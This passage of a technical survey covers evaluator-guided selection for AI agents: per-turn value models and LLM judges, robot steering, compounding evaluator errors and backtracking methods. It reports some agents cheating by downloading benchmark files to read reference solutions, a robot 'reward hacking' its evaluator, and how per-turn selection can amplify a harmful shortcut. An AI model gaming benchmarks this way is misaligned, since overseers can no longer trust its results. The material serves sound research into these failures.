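Zainullina and colleagues tested both kinds of selection with the same evaluator, a value model that took the history and a proposed action as input. They built it from Llama 3.1 70B and trained it on 80,000 successful and failed trajectories. The generators were GPT-4o and a version of Qwen2.5-72B that they trained for this work. The table shows the share of problems solved in a random sample of 50 from SWE-bench Verified.

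| Method | Qwen generator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Best of 4 actions at each turn | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of 5 trajectories | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Both, with 5 trajectories | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Both, with 10 trajectories | 44.1% | Not tested |

The two methods gave similar gains for the Qwen generator, and combining them worked better than either alone. The evaluator also helped GPT-4o, although it wasn't trained on any GPT-4o trajectories. On the full 500-problem benchmark, the Qwen generator solved 40.8% of problems with eight actions per turn and 15 trajectories.

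When Zainullina and colleagues trained the evaluator to give more weight to success further in the future, the agent took more turns and solved more problems. It was less likely to skip steps that bring no immediate progress, such as reproducing a fault before trying to fix it.

There were also signs of overoptimisation. Choosing among more than eight actions brought no further improvement. Selection raised the evaluator's average scores for failed attempts, because it favoured actions that the evaluator overrated. Zainullina and colleagues suggest retraining the evaluator on such attempts, probably several times, since each new version would overrate different actions, which selection would then favour.

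### Mid-Harness

Training a value model on 80,000 trajectories takes a lot of resources. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as judges instead. It sits between the generator and the harness, the software that executes an agent's commands and returns their output. At each turn, Mid-Harness collects several candidate commands, has an evaluator choose one, and passes that one to the harness. The evaluator receives the task, the history and the candidate commands, but not the generator's reasoning.

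The generator was TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for command-line work. It made three attempts at each of 98 tasks from TerminalBench-Lite and succeeded 50.0% of the time without selection. The table shows its success rate with different evaluators.

| Evaluator and format | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None (first command in a valid format) | Not tested | 49.7% |
| TMAX-9B, whole list | 49.3% | 51.0% |
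| TMAX-9B, one at a time | 52.7% | 52.4% |
| TMAX-9B, in pairs | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B after distillation, in pairs | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole list | 64.6% | 68.0% |

The first row shows that sampling eight commands does not raise success by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, raised success by 18 points when it chose among the commands, while TMAX-9B raised it by one point using the same generator and list format. The smaller model was therefore proposing useful commands that it failed to recognise as the evaluator.

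Comparing commands in pairs recovered some of this. Training the evaluator to imitate a stronger model, called distillation, recovered a little more. Kang and colleagues trained a copy of TMAX-9B on about 117,000 comparisons made by GPT-5.6 Sol and left the generator unchanged. The smaller gains are uncertain because there were only 98 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement over no selection is −0.7 to 10.2 points for the untrained evaluator comparing pairs, and 1.4 to 12.9 points after distillation.

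Pairwise comparison also used far more tokens. The untrained evaluator wrote about 126,000 per attempt when it compared pairs, against 600 when it chose from a list. Repeating each comparison five times did not help. With the distilled evaluator, repetition produced about five times as much text, and success fell from 57.1% to 53.4%.

Kang and colleagues also compared turn-level selection with choosing among finished trajectories, using the tournament from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* with the original TMAX-9B as the judge. Choosing among three trajectories succeeded 55.1% of the time, among five 57.1%, and among seven 59.2%. Choosing each command with the distilled evaluator also achieved 57.1%, at about a third of the estimated token cost of choosing among five trajectories. However, turn-level selection had an advantage in this comparison because only its evaluator had learned from GPT-5.6 Sol.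 When both methods used untrained evaluators, turn-level selection (54.8%) did about as well as choosing among three trajectories, and combining the two methods gave 61.2%. With the distilled evaluator, the combination reached 66.3%.

Finished trajectories can also be hard to judge. When the 4-billion-parameter version of TMAX chose among three of its own trajectories, its success rate fell from 38.8% to 34.7%.

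### Agreement with a stronger evaluator in later turns

To see what distillation had changed, Kang and colleagues gave the distilled evaluator and GPT-5.6 Sol the same sets of candidates from stored trajectories on 21 tasks not used in training. The two ranked the same command first in 57.8% of cases, compared with 38.5% before distillation. Agreement was 68% in turns 1–4 but 54% in turns 17–32.

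Agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't measure how often the distilled evaluator was right, because nobody had labelled the commands as correct or incorrect, and GPT-5.6 Sol may itself choose badly. Two commands can also be equally useful, so the evaluators can disagree without either being wrong. If candidates become more alike later in a task, agreement will fall even if the choices are just as good.

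The mix of tasks also changes in later turns, because a task that takes 30 turns contributes many more late decisions than one that takes 18. Long tasks may be harder to judge from the start. The fall could mean that the evaluator makes more mistakes as the history grows, but it doesn't establish that.

Selection with the distilled evaluator still raised success on long tasks. On the 33 tasks where TMAX-9B typically issued at least 25 commands, the gain was 5.1 points, smaller than on medium-length tasks. The 27-billion-parameter version gained 14.1 points on its longest tasks.

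### Turn-BoN

Bhandari and colleagues independently tested almost the same method, which they call Turn-BoN, with larger generators. The evaluator was either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two open-weight models that are stronger than the generators at these tasks. It had no special training and chose from a list. The agents made four attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the table gives the average success rate for the two evaluators.

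| Generator | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon (375 billion parameters) | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

K2-Horizon's success rate was slightly lower with eight candidates than with four, but the difference is nine attempts out of 712 and may be due to chance. More attempts also ran out of time with eight candidates, since every attempt had the same eight-hour limit.

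Doubling the number of candidates helped only when Kimi-K3 was choosing, a difference the averages don't show. For Qwen3.6, successful attempts rose from 189 to 207 out of 356 with Kimi-K3 as the evaluator, but went from 187 to 186 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Selection also changed how the agents worked. They took 40–50% fewer turns, partly because the evaluators favoured responses that chained several commands. The evaluators chose more edits and tests and fewer commands that only read files. Without selection, 4.2% of K2-Horizon's attempts ended because it ran out of room for its history, but this almost never happened with selection. Qwen3.6 submitted fewer wrong solutions.

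Although the attempts were shorter, the generator and evaluator together wrote 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as the generator alone. The evaluator often wrote more than the generator did when working alone. Kimi-K3 scores about 88% on this benchmark as the agent, though in a different harness. A user with access to it might therefore get better results by giving it the task than by having it supervise a weaker model.

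### A condition for improvement

Bhandari and colleagues work out exactly when this kind of selection improves an agent. Let Q(s, a) be the generator's expected success if it takes action a in state s and then carries on without selection. Let V(s) be its expected success if it also chooses the first action in its usual way. Two quantities then determine the result at each state:

- The sampling gain, g(s), is the average Q of the best candidate minus V(s).
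- The selection error, ε(s), is the average Q of the best candidate minus the average Q of the chosen one.

If J is the overall expected success, the change that selection makes is

J(with selection) − J(without) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[g(s) − ε(s)]

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives slightly less weight to later success, and E is an average over the states the agent visits when using selection. Selection improves the agent if the chosen actions beat the generator's average over those states.

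For example, suppose the generator has a 50% chance of success from some state, and the best of four candidates would raise this to 62% on average, a sampling gain of 12 points. If the evaluator's choices average 55%, the selection error is seven points and selection still helps. If they average 48%, the error is 14 points and the agent would do better without the evaluator. Choosing at random makes the selection error equal to the sampling gain, which fits the 49.7% that TMAX-9B achieved with eight candidates and no evaluator.

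The evaluator therefore has to do well in the states that its own choices produce, though it doesn't have to find the best action or even be good at every turn. Good results on stored trajectories from the unaided generator can't guarantee that it will do well in those states, because selection may lead the agent into ones that the trajectories don't contain.

The condition is also hard to check directly. Estimating Q for several actions requires running many continuations from the same state, which is impossible if the environment's state can't be saved and restored. Developers usually have to compare complete attempts with and without selection, as Kang, Bhandari and their colleagues did.

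### Over-optimistic scores in robot control

In a simulator, researchers can restore the state and check what an action would really have done. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to study the evaluator's errors. The robot was controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. π0.5 proposed up to 75 short sequences of movement at a time. The evaluator simulated each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one.

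They then introduced errors into the evaluator's simulation and left the robot's real environment unchanged. One version added random errors of around 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly to commands.

Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its attempts safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. With 75 candidates and a perfect evaluator, safe completion rose to 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. With the three faulty evaluators, selection still helped overall, but most of the safety benefit disappeared, with safe completion averaging 47.0% and violations 9.1%.

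Position errors almost eliminated the gain, leaving safe completion at 44.5%. The winner's curse appeared again with 75 candidates, as the chosen movements had an average predicted score of 0.190 but a true score of 0.020.

On some tasks, more candidates made the robot worse. Its success rate at handing over a can of soda fell from five in ten with five candidates to one in ten with 75. On a group of tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulation, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so they show that this can happen but not how often. The decline on the tasks near people appeared again in a larger set of runs.

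As the number of candidates grew, the evaluator also predicted that more unsafe movements were safe. The count rose from 17 to 50 for one kind of error in the arm's response and from 16 to 42 for the other. A stricter safety rule based on the same predictions would not have stopped these movements, because the evaluator predicted no problem with them.

Soft best-of-n, which chooses less sharply, raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% when the simulated arm responded too strongly, and from 48.7% to 53.0% when it responded too weakly. It did little against position errors. Changing the relative weights of safety and progress had mixed results and made the robot perform worse when the arm responded too weakly.

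### Training an evaluator on failed actions

In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the evaluator itself for household robots. Their simulated agents choose broad actions such as "pick up the apple" or "go to the table", and other software handles the movements. At each turn, a small model based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B proposes 16 actions and gives its reasons. The evaluator writes five assessments of each action, each ending in yes or no, and the agent takes the action with the most yeses.

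Selection did not raise the success rate when the ordinary Qwen model was the evaluator. On the LangR benchmark, success was 64% with selection and 65% without it, and on EB-ALFRED it was 44% either way. Yet a set of ten candidates on LangR contained at least one correct action 89% of the time, according to another model, OpenAI's o3.

The existing training data showed only successful attempts, so an evaluator had no examples of what to reject. Singhi and colleagues had o3 rewrite successful attempts as failures and explain each mistake, such as picking up the wrong object or trying to use an appliance before opening it. After training on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect actions, the same small model raised success to 71% on LangR and 49% on EB-ALFRED. On EB-ALFRED, it also did better than a majority vote among actions with the same number of model calls.

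The trained evaluator also helped larger generators, raising success on EB-ALFRED from 30% to 38% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model more than 20 times the evaluator's size. But the small generator, after training on the same kind of task, reached 44% without an evaluator, so task-specific training seems to have mattered more than size.

A version of the evaluator given no images did equally well on LangR and only slightly worse on EB-ALFRED. It could rely on the generator's written reasoning, which describes the scene. This suggests the evaluator mainly catches reasoning errors. If the generator describes a sponge as a ball, an evaluator that relies on the description can't detect the mistake.

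### Predicting the effect of an action

In all these experiments, the generator often proposed a good action, and the result depended on whether the evaluator could tell what each action would do. The evaluator's general ability helped when it was far above the generator's, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. For small models, training on comparisons or failures mattered more than extra candidates or longer evaluations.

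Kang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, review the cases where their distilled evaluator disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol. Terra classed 1,810 of these cases as clear mistakes by the distilled evaluator. About two thirds of the mistakes concerned the effect of a command or whether it could run.

In one case, the agent had to leave a web service running on port 9090. One candidate would stop every program whose command line contained "9090" or "main.go" and then start the service. Its own command line contained both, so it could shut itself down before starting anything. The distilled evaluator gave this candidate 7 out of 10 and the safer alternative 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave them 2 and 9.

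Strong evaluators make such mistakes too. In a task from the Turn-BoN study, an agent had to merge data from three sources and label the values "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". Qwen3.6 succeeded in all four attempts without selection. When Kimi-K3 selected among eight candidates, it chose one whose script used the labels "a", "b" and "c", mainly because that candidate would also run the script immediately. Five others used the right labels but didn't run anything. The agent later checked its work against the wrong labels, the check passed, and Kimi-K3 approved the submission.

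Telling an evaluator to favour progress can also lead it to reward shortcuts. In one attempt, Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeatedly chose commands that downloaded the benchmark's files and read the reference solution. But a check of 2,300 successful attempts found only 17 that involved cheating of any kind, and selection did not make cheating more common.

An evaluator can rely less on prediction if it chooses actions that test the work. In another Turn-BoN task, the agent was setting up a web server and had just put two lines of a configuration file in the wrong order. All eight candidates wrote the next file, but three also ran the server's configuration check. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose one of those three. The check revealed the mistake, and the agent fixed it on the following turn.

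## Why can evaluator errors grow with the number of turns?

A long task may fail because the evaluator has more chances to make a mistake, or because the evaluator becomes less reliable as the task goes on. A failure rate alone can't distinguish between these causes.

### A constant error rate

Suppose an agent's evaluator has a 3% chance of making an irreparable error on each turn, regardless of what happened earlier. The chance of getting through T turns without such an error is 0.97^T, which is 74% for 10 turns and 22% for 50, even though the error rate per turn stays the same.

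This evaluator may still be very useful. If the generator alone would make a fatal choice on 10% of turns, 35% of runs would survive 10 turns and only 0.5% would survive 50. Selection makes success over 50 turns about 40 times as likely, but nearly four in five runs still fail.

To keep 90% of 50-turn runs intact, the evaluator would have to cut the rate of fatal choices to about 0.2% per turn. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves more generally that a task of L steps succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the chance of error at each step is at most δ/L. The proof adds up the chances of error, so it holds even if the errors depend on one another or on what happened earlier.

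The paper treats coverage errors and selection errors separately at each step. More candidates reduce coverage errors. With repeated comparisons, selection errors shrink in proportion to e^(−2rσ²), where r is the number of comparisons and σ is the evaluator's edge over guessing. An evaluator that is right 60% of the time has an edge of 0.1 and would need about 310 comparisons to bring this term down to 0.2%. This works only if their errors are independent. When Kang and colleagues repeated each comparison five times, their agent did no better.

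Extra sampling is a poor substitute for knowing whether a step is correct. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers tasks of n steps in which an undetected error carries through to the end. In the hardest of these tasks, a system that samples repeatedly without any signal of correctness needs more samples per step as the task gets longer, in proportion to log(n/δ). With a perfect evaluator and fresh attempts after each rejection, the expected cost is

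n(1 + c)/(1 − ε)

Here ε is the generator's error rate and c is the compute needed for one evaluation divided by the compute needed for one attempt. With 50 steps, ε = 10% and c = 1, the task takes as much compute as about 111 attempts, and no errors remain. The compute per step doesn't depend on the length of the task.

### Whether errors at different turns are independent

The 22% figure assumes that every turn carries the same risk, regardless of earlier turns. *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) checked this assumption over a few turns. GPT-4o interviewed other models by asking a question, comparing the answer with a reference solution, and giving feedback on mistakes so that the model could try again. Four of the researchers then judged samples of GPT-4o's work.

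An interview counted as accurate at turn 2 only if the feedback was correct on both turns. If the errors were independent, accuracy should have fallen by about 9% by the second turn and 18% by the third, but it fell by 1.6% and 4%.

The predicted falls correspond to an interviewer that is right about 90% of the time. At that level, the observed figures imply that when the interviewer's first feedback was correct, its second was also correct about 98% of the time. Most of the errors therefore occurred in the same interviews. Kim and colleagues attribute this to early errors influencing later ones, but some answers may have been hard to judge throughout. Two of the interviewer's common faults, repeating the same feedback unchanged and treating the reference solution as the only correct method, would also persist from turn to turn.

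Clustering can greatly change how many runs survive many turns. Suppose one task in ten has a 30% risk of a fatal choice on every turn, and the other nine have none. The average risk on the first turn is still 3%, but 90% of runs survive 50 turns, compared with 22% when every task has a 3% risk on every turn. An average error rate from short tasks can therefore greatly overstate the losses on long ones. It can also understate them if the evaluator gets worse as the task goes on, and three turns with a reference solution at hand are too few to rule that out.

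### Recovery from mistakes

Many mistakes aren't fatal. An agent that breaks a program can read the error message and fix it. Suppose it has a 2% chance per turn of going off track and, once off track, a chance b per turn of returning. The share of runs off track after t turns is

0.02/(0.02 + b) · (1 − (0.98 − b)^t)

| Chance of returning per turn | Off track after 10 turns | After 20 | After 50 | Long run |
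|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| 2% | 17% | 28% | 44% | 50% |
| None | 18% | 33% | 64% | 100% |

With a 10% chance of returning, the share levels off near 17%, because as many runs return each turn as go astray. The three cases are still similar after 10 turns, so short tasks are a poor test of recovery.

The evaluator affects both chances. To recover from a mistake, the generator has to propose a repair, and the evaluator has to choose it over candidates that continue without one. An evaluator that accepted the mistake as correct may not favor the repair. This happened with the mislabelled data in the Turn-BoN study, where Kimi-K3 chose the wrong labels and later approved the submission.

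Whether a system can go back determines which mistakes it can recover from. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) studies a solver that builds solutions to logic problems step by step, while an evaluator tells it to continue or go back. If the evaluator abandons a partial solution that could have succeeded, the solver loses that path. With M decisions along the path and a probability α of wrongly abandoning it at each, the path survives with probability at least (1 − α)^M, the same formula as for fatal choices. If the evaluator wrongly tells the solver to continue, an exhaustive solver eventually runs out of options on that branch and goes back, so the mistake only adds time.

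For an agent that can't undo its actions, wrongly accepting an action is instead the more harmful error. It may do lasting damage, while wrongly rejecting an action leaves the environment unchanged and the agent can propose another. Reasoning systems that may decline to answer are in a similar position. In the analysis in *Verify to Amplify* (2026), accepting a faulty step can lead to a wrong answer, and rejecting a correct one can lead to an unnecessary "I don't know". A developer therefore has to know which kind of error the system can tolerate before adjusting how strict the evaluator is.

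### Noise partly cancels and bias does not

Some errors can add up or cancel, depending on their direction. Suppose an agent draws up a budget one item at a time, and the evaluator chooses among several cost estimates for each item. If its choices are typically £100 too high or too low, at random, many of the errors cancel, and the total after 100 items is typically off by about £1,000. If the evaluator always chose an estimate £100 too low, the total would be £10,000 too low.

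Independent errors with standard deviation s grow to s√T over T turns, while a constant bias b grows to bT. The bias becomes the larger of the two when

T > (s/b)²

If each item has £100 of random error and a bias of £10, the total bias matches the total random error after 100 items. The bias is hard to notice in any single choice, but after 400 items it contributes £4,000 of error, against £2,000 from random error.

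Averaging repeated evaluations reduces random error but not bias. If averaging four independent evaluations halves the random error to £50, the total will be more accurate, but bias will be the larger source of error after 25 items. The preferences for confident wording and markdown described in earlier sections are also biases, and they could push a long document in the same direction at every turn, even if each choice looked reasonable.

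Errors on different turns do not always offset one another. If an agent deletes the wrong file on one turn and keeps an unnecessary file on another, the second mistake does not undo the first.

### Selection pressure adds up over turns

Choosing one candidate out of n can move the output only a limited distance from what the generator would normally produce. An agent that chooses at every turn can move much further. By the chain rule for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the divergence of a whole trajectory is the sum of the average divergences at its turns. The environment's replies add nothing, because selection doesn't change how it responds to a given action. The single-choice bound therefore becomes

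divergence ≤ T · (log n − (n − 1)/n)

With eight candidates on each of 40 turns, this gives about 48 nats, the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms. Choosing once among eight finished trajectories gives at most 1.2 nats, although both methods sample 320 actions. Reaching 48 nats that way would take about 2 × 10²¹ finished trajectories.

An evaluator's errors can have a much larger effect when it chooses among actions at every turn than when it chooses among whole trajectories. Suppose a harmful shortcut requires a particular action on each of ten turns, and the generator proposes each of these actions 10% of the time. Without selection, the agent completes the shortcut once in 10 billion runs. An evaluator that mistakenly favours the shortcut and chooses among eight trajectories can raise this to at most eight in 10 billion. If it instead chooses among eight actions at every turn,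 the required action is among the eight 57% of the time, and the agent completes the shortcut about once in 280 runs.

The bound does not show that selection at every turn will go wrong. It is only an upper limit, and the true divergence is much smaller if the candidates are near-duplicates. A perfect evaluator may also move the agent's behaviour as far as a bad one. A developer can't use the curves that Gao and colleagues measured for single answers to estimate the damage at 48 nats, because those curves don't apply to other methods.

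When the bound is large, a developer can't rely on the generator's normal behaviour to limit the damage from evaluator errors. Very rare behaviour stays rare after one choice among eight trajectories, but over 40 choices the agent's behaviour depends much more on the evaluator's judgement.

### Early choices lead to unfamiliar states

So far the evaluator's error rate has been treated as constant from turn to turn. It can also rise, because a mistake may lead to a situation that the evaluator's training didn't cover. The standard analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a learner's actions change the situations it meets later, so it may soon receive inputs unlike its training examples.

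Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

The bound assumes nothing about how the learner behaves in situations the expert never reaches, so it must cover the worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) briefly explains why the bound grows with the square of T, the number of steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a learner that never recovers gets all the remaining T − t + 1 steps wrong.

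With ε = 0.1%, such a learner gets an average of 1.3 steps wrong out of 50 and 4.9 out of 100. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the average number of wrong steps but only about doubles the chance of making any mistake, from 4.9% to 9.5%. The error rate per step is 0.1% on the expert's path, but it averages 2.5% over the 50-step run and 4.9% over the 100-step run. A developer who tested the learner only on the expert's path would miss this rise.

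Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show quadratic growth, citing an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the program has a 1% error rate when the previous item is correct, the example's formula gives an average of 9.4 mistakes over 50 items when it has to use its own predictions, compared with 0.5 if the previous item were always correct.

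They also show when the extra cost grows only linearly. Suppose ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and each mistake adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost over T steps is then at most uTε. If the expert could repair any mistake within about three steps, u would be about 3, and an error rate of 0.1% would add at most 0.15 to the cost over 50 steps. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

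Their training method, DAgger, aims for a low error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The learner runs, the expert says what it would have done in each situation, and the developer adds these examples to the training data and trains again. Ross and colleagues found that this worked better than earlier methods at driving a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that DAgger can't improve on simple copying in the worst case.

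The argument also applies to evaluators if we replace the expert with a perfect evaluator. This is one reason an evaluator that does well on stored trajectories may do worse in live use. Mid-Harness agrees less with a stronger evaluator in later turns, which would fit this explanation, though there are other possible explanations.

However, T²ε is an upper limit on the damage, and the actual damage can be smaller. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that the bound doesn't depend on the amount of training data. In the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that the square is unavoidable, a learner could have mastered the task from a single demonstration. Evaluators also often learn from both failed and successful attempts, as Zainullina and colleagues' evaluator did, so they have seen some mistakes before.

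### How small scoring errors build up within an answer

The same problem arises when a value model guides a language model token by token. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse a common method that weights each possible next token by how likely the generator is to write it and by the value model's score for the answer so far with that token added. With perfect scores, this produces exactly the right distribution of answers, which for a task with a pass/fail check is the distribution of the generator's answers that pass.

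Their first example shows that small errors can spoil this. The generator writes a string of length H, choosing each letter at random from *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string passes if it contains no *c*. The correct output is therefore a random mix of *a* and *b*. The value model scores every partial string correctly except those ending in *a*, whose scores are too high by a factor of 1 + ε.

If ε is 10%, the system writes "a" about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters, that adds about two extra a's, well within the normal variation of about five. In a string of 10,000, it adds about 238, while the normal variation is only about 50. Total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same event, rises from about 0.19 to 0.98. It grows roughly as ε√H until it nears its maximum of 1, because the number of extra a's grows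 in proportion to H, while the normal variation grows in proportion to √H.

In the second example, the generator writes zeros and ones at random, and the ideal output contains about 73% ones. The value model's scores lag by one token, so each partial string gets the score that was correct before its last token was added. When the system chooses between a zero and a one, both options therefore get the same score, and it produces 50% ones however long it continues. The score reflects whether a choice was good only after the next token, when the system can't go back and change it.

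Beam search can fail even when the value model is exact. Suppose one opening always leads to a very small reward, while another leads to the full reward if a particular ten-digit ending follows. The second opening has half the value of the first when averaged over random endings. In a 20-digit version, beam search drops the second opening even if it keeps 512 partial answers, and ends with a reward of about 0.002. Sampling answers in proportion to their reward gives an average reward of at least a third. The number of partial answers beam search would have to keep to avoid this failure grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

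### A random walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a method called VGB that can delete tokens as well as add them. It treats all partial answers as a tree and walks on it at random. From any partial answer, it can add a token or remove the last one, with these weights:

- Adding a token: the generator's probability for that token times the value model's score for the longer answer.
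- Removing the last token: the value model's score for the current answer.

Suppose the current answer scores 0.4, and the generator gives each of two possible next tokens a 50% chance. If the longer answers score 0.6 and 0.2, the weights are 0.3 and 0.1 for adding a token and 0.4 for going back. The system goes back half the time, as it always does when an answer's score equals the average score of its continuations. If both longer answers score only 0.1, the weight for adding each token is 0.05, and the system goes back 80% of the time. The system can therefore undo a choice even if the low scores it leads to appear only later.

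The method tolerates errors in the intermediate scores. If the walk runs long enough, it visits each finished answer in proportion to the generator's probability of writing it times its final score. The scores of partial answers affect how quickly the walk reaches these proportions, but they don't change the proportions. Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum invented a special case of this walk in 1989 to turn rough counts of a problem's solutions into accurate random samples of them.

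The main guarantee assumes that the system can score finished answers exactly and that every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. The walk then needs about H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get as close as desired to the right distribution. If the walk stops at an unfinished answer, the system runs it again, so the total number of steps grows roughly as H³. A modified walk reduces this to H². Larger errors in the intermediate scores slow the method but don't make its final distribution less accurate.

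A second guarantee no longer requires the final scores to be exact, and the intermediate ones need to be accurate only on average over the answers that the system should produce. This guarantee is weaker, ensuring only that VGB gives most good answers a probability not too far below the one they should have, and the number of steps can grow as H⁵.

A value model's average error has to be measured over the right set of answers, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that low error on the generator's ordinary output isn't enough. In a 20-digit version of their example, good answers start with ten zeros, which the generator writes once in 1,024 attempts, and the ideal distribution puts at least half of its probability on one particular ending. The value model's scores correctly guide the search to the ten zeros but give no information about the ending. Its error averaged over ordinary output is only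 about 0.1%, because that output rarely includes the answers that a search following the scores always reaches. Without a separate check on finished answers, no method can reliably find the ending.

### Tests of backtracking

The tests used small models and short outputs. In one, Rohatgi and colleagues trained value models on the a, b and c task, with strings of 5 to 10 letters. VGB stayed closer to the right distribution than the same weighting without backtracking, and its advantage was largest for the longer strings. In another, an error was hard for the value model to detect until the next digit. Once the value model had learned to recognise errors at that point, VGB found valid strings faster than the method without backtracking, and its advantage again grew with length.

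In a third test, a small language model had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket had a partner. The model had seen mostly square brackets in training, and the test string began with round ones. The table shows 3,000 completions by each method. All methods used the same trained value model, and none used exact final scores.

| Method | Average steps | Accuracy | Different correct completions |
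|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Weighted choice, no backtracking | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Best of 8 at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 at each token | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |

Backtracking raised accuracy from 58.0% to 93.2% with the same value model, but took about 23 times as many steps. The version with momentum, which changes direction less often, needed far fewer steps. Without backtracking, errors often occurred between the fourth and eighth of the 17 tokens, and the average score dropped soon afterwards. The value model could therefore detect many errors shortly after failing to reject them.

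Best-of-8 at each token was slightly more accurate than VGB and took about a third of the steps, so it was the better choice for a user who needed only one correct completion. But it produced only 18 different correct completions. With 32 candidates at each token, accuracy fell and all the correct completions were identical, which shows how strong the effect of repeated selection can be after only 17 choices.

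Backtracking also helped without a trained value model. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a 32-token text without the letter e, which it managed in only 6 of 10,000 unaided attempts. Blocking every token that contained an e often led to awkward sentences, because the model could reach a point where no natural next word avoided the letter. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's texts more coherent. On a task of writing test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the right distribution of lengths more closely, but the two methods were about equal in data types and variety.

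*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the idea to models that generate continuous data by gradually removing noise. Its method repeatedly adds noise back and removes it, much as VGB deletes and rewrites tokens. In a two-dimensional test with a faulty evaluator, the distance from the target distribution fell from 2.78 after 512 finished samples to 1.07 after 32,768, close to the 1.00 reached with an exact evaluator. Methods that ran many samples in parallel without adding noise back still gave distorted results when the evaluator's errors were large.

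All of these systems can erase a step completely, but an agent often can't erase an action it has already taken. If the action was a mistake, the agent depends on the evaluator to detect that a repair is needed, even though the same evaluator allowed the mistake.

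## How do false statements in the history affect later turns?

A language model has no memory of a conversation apart from the conversation's text. At every turn, the software sends it the history again, followed by the new message. If the evaluator accepts a false statement at turn 2, the generator receives that statement in its input at turn 3, and so does any evaluator that is given the history. Nothing marks the statement as less reliable than the text around it.

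False statements in the history can cause later errors in two ways. The model can reason correctly from a false statement and reach a false conclusion. It can also become more likely to make new mistakes simply because its history contains old ones.

### A false date over three turns

In the earlier example, a user uploads a company's annual report, which doesn't give a founding year. One of four summaries includes an invented founding year, 1987, though the company actually dates from 2009. The evaluator keeps that summary because it looks the most complete.

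At turn 2, the user asks whether the company can apply for a grant for firms under 20 years old. The table shows how an evaluator might score two candidates, depending on what it reads.

| Candidate | Score with the history | Score with only the report and the question |
|---|---|---|
| No, the company dates from 1987 and is too old | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| The report gives no founding year, so check the company register | 0.5 | 0.8 |

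When the evaluator sees the history, the false answer looks direct and consistent, while the correct one seems to overlook a known fact. The system returns the false answer, and the user doesn't apply. At turn 3, the user asks for a company profile. The history now contains 1987 twice, and all four candidates repeat it. A better evaluator could have corrected the mistake at turn 2, but at turn 3 it has no correct candidate to choose.

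Trusting the history can be reasonable. If 95% of the statements that the evaluator accepted earlier were true, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of 1987. If the evaluator then rereads the report and counts the missing date as 4 to 1 evidence against 1987, the odds are still almost 5 to 1 in favour of the false date. At turn 3, an evaluator that treats the second mention as independent confirmation would raise the odds to about 90 to 1, although the generator only copied the date from the first mention.

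### Inherited mistakes and new ones

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) used a very simple task to test whether a model inherits errors from its history. The small model Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, received one record per message and had to give a running count of the records in each answer. When its history was unaltered, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it, even though its history still contained every record.

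Each later answer correctly added one to the number before it, so the model carried an earlier mistake forward but made no new ones. When Serval put the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps.

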